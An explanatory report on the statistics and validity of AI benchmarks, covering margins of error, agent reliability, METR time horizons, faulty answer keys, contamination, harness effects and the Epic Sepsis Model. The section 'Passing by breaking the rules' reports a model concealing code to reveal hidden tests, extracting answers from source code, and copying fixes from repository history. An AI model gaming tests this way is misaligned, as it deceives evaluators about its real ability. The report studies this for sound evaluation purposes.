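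A comparison between two systems can be more precise than either system's score if both answer the same questions. Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 questions right and model B gets 385, a lead of three points. If the tester treats the two scores as separate samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 5.1 points, so the lead could easily be chance. But suppose both models get the same 375 questions right and the same 90 wrong, A alone gets 25 right, and B alone gets 10 right. Most of the uncertainty in each score then comes from whether the test happened to contain hard questions, which affects both models alike. A paired analysis uses the difference on each question, which cancels much of this shared uncertainty. The margin falls to about 2.3 points, so chance would not easily explain the lead.

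Detecting a small lead still takes a large test. Miller calculates, using plausible assumed values, that a benchmark needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference that isn't there. Asking each question several times reduces the variance of a score, but it can't remove the part that comes from the choice of questions. In his example, four answers per question halve the variance, and no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds of it.

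NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across all similar questions, and the margin of error depends on which one the evaluator wants. The simple formula is valid for accuracy across all similar questions. It gives too wide a margin for accuracy on the benchmark itself, because the evaluator already has every question and the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark while the evidence about similar questions remains inconclusive. Buyers usually need to compare models across similar questions, since their staff will ask questions that are not on the benchmark.

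Keller and colleagues also recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. They tried it on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals than simple averaging for accuracy on similar questions, though it relies on more assumptions about the data. It can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency in a model's answers to the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives an example in which a group of models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables of data and on questions about whether arguments were logically valid. The models' answers to the same question varied more from run to run for the logic questions.

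### Failures too rare to appear in a test

The standard error formula doesn't work when a system makes no mistakes in testing. If a triage tool handles 500 cases correctly, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, as though the tester could be certain that the tool never fails. A different calculation gives a sensible margin.

If the tool's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The tester wants the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of no failures, so she sets (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

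After 500 perfect results, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. At a hospital with 50,000 emergency patients a year, that could still mean up to 300 failures a year. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show they were as safe as human drivers. US drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the required distance, about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.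 At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Driving 275 million miles would show only that the cars were no worse than people, which is the easiest case to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock estimated that the required distance ranged from hundreds of millions of miles to hundreds of billions, depending on what a developer wanted to show. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

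Developers can learn faster from less serious events. Americans reported about 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so the same rule requires only about 3.9 million miles without an injury. But developers can infer little about deaths from this unless fatal and nonfatal accidents have similar causes.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same. A million miles on dry motorways provide little evidence about icy city streets, and a software update may leave the developer unsure how many of the earlier miles still count. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in a million conversations, testers need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. At 100 million conversations a day, the same chatbot would give about 100 harmful answers daily.

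### Success on every run

An average score also does not show whether a system will succeed every time someone relies on it. If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 43%. An office that gives such an agent eight jobs a day should expect at least one failure on most days.

Repeated runs of the same task are often not independent, because some tasks are much harder for an agent than others. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both have an average success rate of 90%. For a task chosen at random, the first agent has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, and the second has a 90% chance. The second agent is easier to manage, since its users can learn which tasks to do themselves.

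Real agents fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each task in that last third, the chance of eight successes in a row on a random task would be about 33%. An evaluator who knew only the 50% average and assumed independent runs would calculate 0.4%. The same assumption would also make retrying look more useful than it is, because retries do not help on tasks the agent always fails.

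Failures on different tasks can also be linked. A faulty update or an unclear sentence in an agent's standing instructions may cause many tasks to fail on the same day. The office would then have more days without failures than the 43% figure implies, but its bad days would have more failures.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times to see how consistent agents are. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks came from two benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 general tasks such as finding information online and working with files, and τ-bench, in which an agent handles customers' requests. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

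Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency on each task by taking the share of successful runs, doubling it, subtracting one and squaring the result. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs.

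They also tested whether agents could cope with changed conditions. In one test, they made tools fail at random, with errors such as time-outs, and most models handled this well. In another, they reworded the instructions to look like a hurried customer's message, with typos and abbreviations. Many models did worse, even though the meaning was the same.

Their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence ratings, rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. This is good evidence that higher accuracy does not automatically bring equal gains in reliability, but the size of the gap is less certain. It could change with a different way of averaging the measures or a different harness, and they used only one harness for each benchmark.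 Twenty-six tasks is also a small sample. By the standard error formula, an 80% score from one run of each task has a margin of error of about 15 points, and repeating the same tasks reduces that margin only partly.

Reliability matters more when no one reviews a system's output before it takes effect. A programmer who reviews an AI's code can catch many of its mistakes. If an agent issues refunds without review, each mistake reaches a customer or the company's accounts.

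### Time horizons

Agents tend to fail more often on longer tasks, so their average score depends on how many long tasks the tester includes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposes a measure that accounts for length, called the 50% time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish much faster than people.

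METR estimates the horizon in several steps. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete the tasks, and records how long they take. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. It then runs the agent several times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

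Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is 50%. METR uses the same curve to find the 80% horizon, which is the task length where that chance is 80%.

The two horizons can be far apart. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A user who can accept failure half the time could consider giving it tasks more than ten times as long as a user who can accept failure only one time in five. Many users need a higher success rate than either, and METR (2026) notes that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

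METR does not publish a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, which matches the rule of three, since 3/300 is 1%. METR can't reliably read the figure off its existing curve, because it has too little data to check the curve's shape there. For Opus 4.5, the two published horizons imply a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure mainly reflects the shape of the curve.

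The 80% horizon has a milder version of this problem because METR estimates it from the same curve as the 50% horizon. An analysis by METR (2026) shows how this can mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but had failed a few tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When the analyst changed all those failures to successes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the model's results had only improved. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Without the failures on short tasks, the best-fitting curve stayed high for those tasks and then dropped more steeply.

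The margins of error are also wide. For Opus 4.5's original 50% horizon, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR (2026) measured the model again with 228 tasks instead of 170, the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made its curves too shallow and so raised the 50% horizons of recent models. It also found that other reasonable curves could lower those horizons by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

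A horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with clear goals, and METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where an agent must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

The trend over time is more dependable than any single horizon, because an error that doubles every model's horizon leaves the growth rate unchanged. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But the choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR moved to the larger task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer ones rose.

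## Does a benchmark score measure what it claims to measure?

A model can score 80% on a benchmark, with a margin of error of one point, and still be poor at the work its buyers need. The margin of error accounts only for chance variation in the score. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers name. Psychologists developed the concept for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and people who test AI for "reasoning" or "safety" face the same difficulty.

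### From a claim to a score

Suppose a developer claims that its model can do software engineering. To support this claim with a score, evaluators have to define software engineering, choose a kind of task to represent it, and write or collect the test items. They then connect the model to a harness, mark its answers and decide what the total means.

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, shows how much these decisions narrow the claim. Software engineers talk to clients, design new programs, review one another's code and keep old systems running. SWE-bench tests one part of the job, resolving reported issues in existing code. Its items are issues that people had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the original report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. It succeeds if the new code passes two sets of hidden tests, one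 that checks the fix and one that checks whether existing features still work.

Each step can go wrong. A model that does well on well-known Python projects may do badly on a bank's private code in another language. A problem description may omit something that the hidden tests require. The harness may discard the model's earlier work halfway through a task, and the tests may reject good code or accept bad code. A reader may take "resolved 80% of these issues" to mean "can do 80% of an engineer's job". Some of these faults raise the score and others lower it, so nobody can tell from the score alone how far off it is, or in which direction.

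### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how carefully researchers take these steps. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for language-model benchmarks left 2,189, and an AI model, GPT-4o mini, cut those to 522. Then 29 experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each article, an expert answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims.

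Most articles (78.2%) defined the quality their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About one in eight used only items from datasets that happened to be available, which can skew a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, students sit AIME, a mathematics exam, without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% gave any evidence that their benchmark had construct validity.

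Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist. Benchmark makers should:

- define the quality precisely, and score its parts separately
- keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score
- choose items that represent the whole range of tasks
- report the weaknesses of any dataset they reuse
- check for leaked items and keep some items back
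- use statistics to compare models
- study the errors that models make
- explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the quality.

They try the list on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judge the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics. They are less sure that it is a valid test of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

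The percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it records mainly what authors reported. A benchmark may work well without a stated justification or contain wrong answers despite a careful one.

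### Wrong answer keys

Three audits in 2026 examined the benchmark problems themselves. OpenAI had improved SWE-bench in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it audited that set and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). In July it audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). In June, Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems by expert mathematicians (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

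| Benchmark | Items the auditors examined | Reviewers | Faulty items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 problems) | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs | At least six engineers per problem | At least 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro (731 public tasks) | 286 that an automated filter flagged | AI agents with a researcher and, separately, five engineers per task | 200 according to the agents (27.4% of all 731), 249 according to the engineers (34.1%) |
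| FrontierMath (350 problems) | The whole set | AI-assisted review, then people | 42% of the 350 |

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. About 30% of all tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, so it looks worse than the benchmark it was supposed to replace.

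Most of the faults in SWE-bench Verified were tests that rejected correct code. In one problem, the tests called a function, `get_annotation`, that the problem description never named. A programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three bugs that the original programmers had fixed at once, but the description mentioned only one of them.

A model that solved every sound problem in SWE-bench Verified and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to improve by solving sound problems. But models do sometimes pass faulty problems. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible as written. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate of 80.3% equals about 587 tasks. Even by the agents' lower count of faults, at most 531 tasks are sound,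 so the top model must have passed at least 56 faulty ones.

How auditors choose their sample affects which faults they find. An audit that starts from a model's failures will find tests that are too strict but mostly miss tests that accept incomplete work. The filter for SWE-bench Pro also covered successful attempts, and the engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

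Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in FrontierMath and removed 12, according to systems-analysis.ru. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores then rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The faulty answers had made every model look weaker than it was but had little effect on comparisons between models.

### Test items in the training data

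Developers train language models on enormous amounts of public text and code, which can include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. Researchers call this contamination. It lets a model score well from memory, and it can happen even when developers don't intend to cheat.

The simplest of several ways to look for contamination is to search for the test's wording in other text. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and classed 13.8% as contaminated. Reddy estimated that this raised accuracy by 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the subject area. The highest contamination rate, 66.7% in philosophy, probably rests on about nine questions, since 513 questions spread evenly over 57 subjects would be nine per subject. Text matching misses paraphrases, and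 a match does not prove that a particular model learned from the text.

A second method is to try to get the model to recite the test. OpenAI gave its model GPT-5 the details of each SWE-bench Verified problem and up to 15 turns to get three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to reproduce them. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID number. Another model checked that GPT-5's questions had not given the answer away. This method can show that a model has seen an item, but a model that fails to recite one may still have learned from it.

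Evaluators can also write new questions of the same kind and compare models' scores on the two sets. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on a fresh set of questions similar to GSM8K's, which probably indicates contamination. The new questions have to be as hard as the originals, or the difference in scores could reflect difficulty instead.

Researchers measure how much contamination can raise scores by contaminating a model on purpose. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model was trained further on about 10,000 clean examples plus three full copies of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, while the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5%. The gain was 18 points on one mathematics contest and zero on another. This was heavy contamination, so most accidental leaks should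 have a smaller effect. The same model averaged 61.2% after training on 1.2 million clean examples, so a high score alone is not a sign of contamination.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) used 74 controlled models to calibrate a detection method, then applied it to 47 publicly released ones. Some of the controlled models had a known amount of contamination, while others had learned only from a benchmark's legitimate training data. Contamination raised the released models' scores by similar amounts, so it rarely changed their order. If that holds more widely, contamination matters less to a buyer choosing the better of two models than to a hospital that requires at least 90% accuracy. All the controlled models were versions of Llama 2, which dates from 2023, so the method may be less sensitive on newer and larger models.

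### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many levels an AI completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives the model scores of 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another. Both scores date from 3 September 2026, as Buntz (2026) reported that day in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

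ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. In it, the model chooses which notes to carry from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record of the game when it gets too long.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how much memory affects a model's score. The official harness then in use discarded the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

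Astra's score depended more on the harness than on how long the model reasoned. With reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is almost as large at the maximum setting, where Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter.

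OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize wants to compare systems on equal terms, and believes that a truly general AI should cope with the Standard harness. Each approach supports a different claim. A company that plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own software learns more from the 99.9% score, while a researcher who wants to compare developers needs one harness for all of them. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the higher score.

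Comparing scores from different harnesses is a clear mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score. The standard harness may have lowered other models' scores too. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with an official score of 30.16%, but no independent party appears to have confirmed the claim.

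### Passing by breaking the rules

An agent that can run code may find a way to pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness, and the 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

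| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first estimate measures what Sol achieved within the rules. It may understate the model's ability, because Sol might have solved some tasks legitimately if it had not found a shortcut. The last estimate includes every pass, however Sol obtained it, so it counts as solved some tasks that the model may be unable to do. Leaving out the attempts that used shortcuts removed all the data from several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

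METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. The cheating rate is itself useful to a user who cares whether an agent follows instructions, although METR notes that the wording of the prompts can affect it.

The same thing happens on coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro's tasks come from real projects, and a project's stored history can contain the fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from that history. According to the software company Hyrax (2026), Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions.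 When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Looking up an existing fix is often sensible in real work, so whether it counts as cheating depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

### Choosing which results to publish

Even valid scores can mislead if developers publish only the best ones. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. It uses a statistical model to turn the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-scoring model's answer about 64% of the time.

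*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, because the top version usually owes its place partly to luck. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies of a model, each scored with a margin of error of about 21 points, the best score would on average be roughly 20 points above the true one.

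In a small test, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to the leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, disputes much of this. LMArena points out that the two identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was within ordinary noise. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. It also says its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several versions.

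LMArena has the stronger argument about how much luck alone raises a score. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a gain of 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another, and the result depends on how much they assume the versions differ. Votes cast after a company chooses which version to release carry no selection bias, so a score based only on those votes would be fair to that version. But LMArena's reply does not answer the main objection, which is that cherry-picking gives companies a reason to game the system and hides the scores of their weaker versions. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first response skipped over the cherry-picking.

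Private testing also gives developers more of the visitors' questions to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data. When the researchers raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

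The rules have since partly changed. LMArena (2025) still let a developer test several versions privately and shared the results only with that developer, but it marked scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrived after release. The leaderboard, now called Arena, also requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they release (Arena, 2026).

### What the remedies cost

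A held-out test set makes leaks less likely, but it also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, and many errors remained until Epoch AI reviewed the problems itself. The secrecy is also incomplete, because an evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's computers to test a model that runs only there. Keeping the questions secret also doesn't prevent developers from training on very similar ones.

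Item audits take much skilled labour. The engineers who created SWE-bench Verified made about 5,100 reviews, and the later audit needed at least 828 more. AI agents can now do part of this work, but on SWE-bench Pro the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' findings in only 74% of cases. Fixing a benchmark by removing the items that one developer's model fails can favour that model. Auditors can reduce this bias by reviewing the whole set, or by also reviewing a random sample of the items that the model passed.

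New questions avoid old leaks, and in some subjects they don't need an answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved as of August 2026. The problems are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, so the benchmark needs no answer key that could leak or be wrong. But such problems are scarce, and each can no longer be used once its solution is published. With only 68 problems, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points as an estimate of performance on similar problems. Few other fields have anything like Lean. For office work, OpenAI has experts write private tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, which it describes as resource-intensive.

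Publishing the harness takes little extra work, because the evaluator has already written it. ARC Prize publishes its code and now labels each score with the harness that produced it. Readers can then see why two scores differ, but they still have to decide which harness is closest to how they use the model.

Outside reruns can catch a flattering set-up or selective reporting, but they are expensive when the systems tested are agents. ARC Prize lists 12 runs of Astra, at six reasoning settings on two harnesses, which cost about $358,500 in total. A rerun also repeats any faults in the benchmark's tasks. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, tested every model with the same set-up. This made the scores easier to compare, but CAIS used the benchmark's public tasks, about 30% of which OpenAI later judged to be broken.

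## Do test results carry over to real use?

A benchmark score describes only the cases in the benchmark, even if the answer key is correct, no questions have leaked and the harness is suitable. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds in other places, times and conditions. The main threat to it is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a developer uses to build or test a system and the cases it handles in real use.

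Sometimes real use differs from the test only in the mix of cases. Suppose a triage tool is right about 95% of simple cases and 70% of complicated ones. It scores 90% on a test set where 80% of the cases are simple, but 80% at a specialist hospital where only 40% are. An evaluator who knows both rates and the hospital's mix of patients can predict this drop by reweighting the test results. Reweighting fails if the link between the inputs and the right answer changes, for example because a new disease causes the same fever that used to indicate a different illness.

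The Epic Sepsis Model, which scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff above a threshold, has had trouble with differences between hospitals and changes over time. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that the model's alerts also jumped when COVID-19 arrived, even though hospitals had cancelled surgeries and had fewer patients.

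### Four steps from past records to everyday use

Evaluators can gather field evidence in four steps, each closer to ordinary use than the one before.

| Step | What the evaluator does | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New dataset from another site | Runs the system on past records that the developer never had | A good score that depends on the developer's own data | Whether live data will arrive complete and on time |
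| Silent running | Runs the system on live cases beside current practice and hides its output from staff | Failures caused by late or missing data | How people will respond to the output |
| Randomised trial | Assigns people by chance to a group with the system or a group without it | Other differences between the groups as the cause of the result | Rare harms, other settings and later versions |
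| Observation in use | Tracks results after adoption | Failure rates too high to fit a long record | Whether the system caused the results |

Running the system silently also keeps it from influencing its own test. If staff see an alert and order antibiotics, the evaluator can't tell what the staff would have done without the alert.

The last step covers far more cases than a trial can, but it provides weaker evidence of cause and effect. It has no randomly chosen control group, so the evaluator has to construct a baseline, and the conclusion depends on how well the baseline matches.

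### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on records from the University of Michigan's hospitals. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

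The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Michigan used a threshold within Epic's suggested range, according to the AI Incident Database. At that threshold, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Reassessing patients at every high score to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours would have taken 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation. Early warning matters most for patients whose doctors are slow to act, and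 the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap between the two AUCs to Epic's definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. A model can do well by that definition by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, but then the doctor learns little from the alert. A later study supports this explanation. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, also from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

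According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before use. The threshold cannot explain the low AUC, which takes every threshold into account, and a higher threshold would not have caught any of the cases the model missed. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, since the model's AUC in outside tests has ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, as *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at a South Carolina health system that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. Hospitals care about reducing deaths, but the link alone does not show that the alerts prevented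 any.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The study compared the sites at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | Threshold (0 to 100) | Alerts that were right |
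| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

This time the AUCs broadly matched Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version, running silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. But a hospital still cannot copy another's settings. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best AUC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon or Emory, because sepsis was rarer there.

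The new figures may overstate the model's performance. Staff could see its alerts, which may have led them to order the blood cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to define sepsis. Hiding the alerts from staff would have avoided this, but the hospitals relied on them for patient care. Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The study was also not designed to find out whether the alerts reduce deaths.

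### When the public asks a chatbot

How useful a language model's advice is to the public depends on what people tell it and what they do with its answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider.

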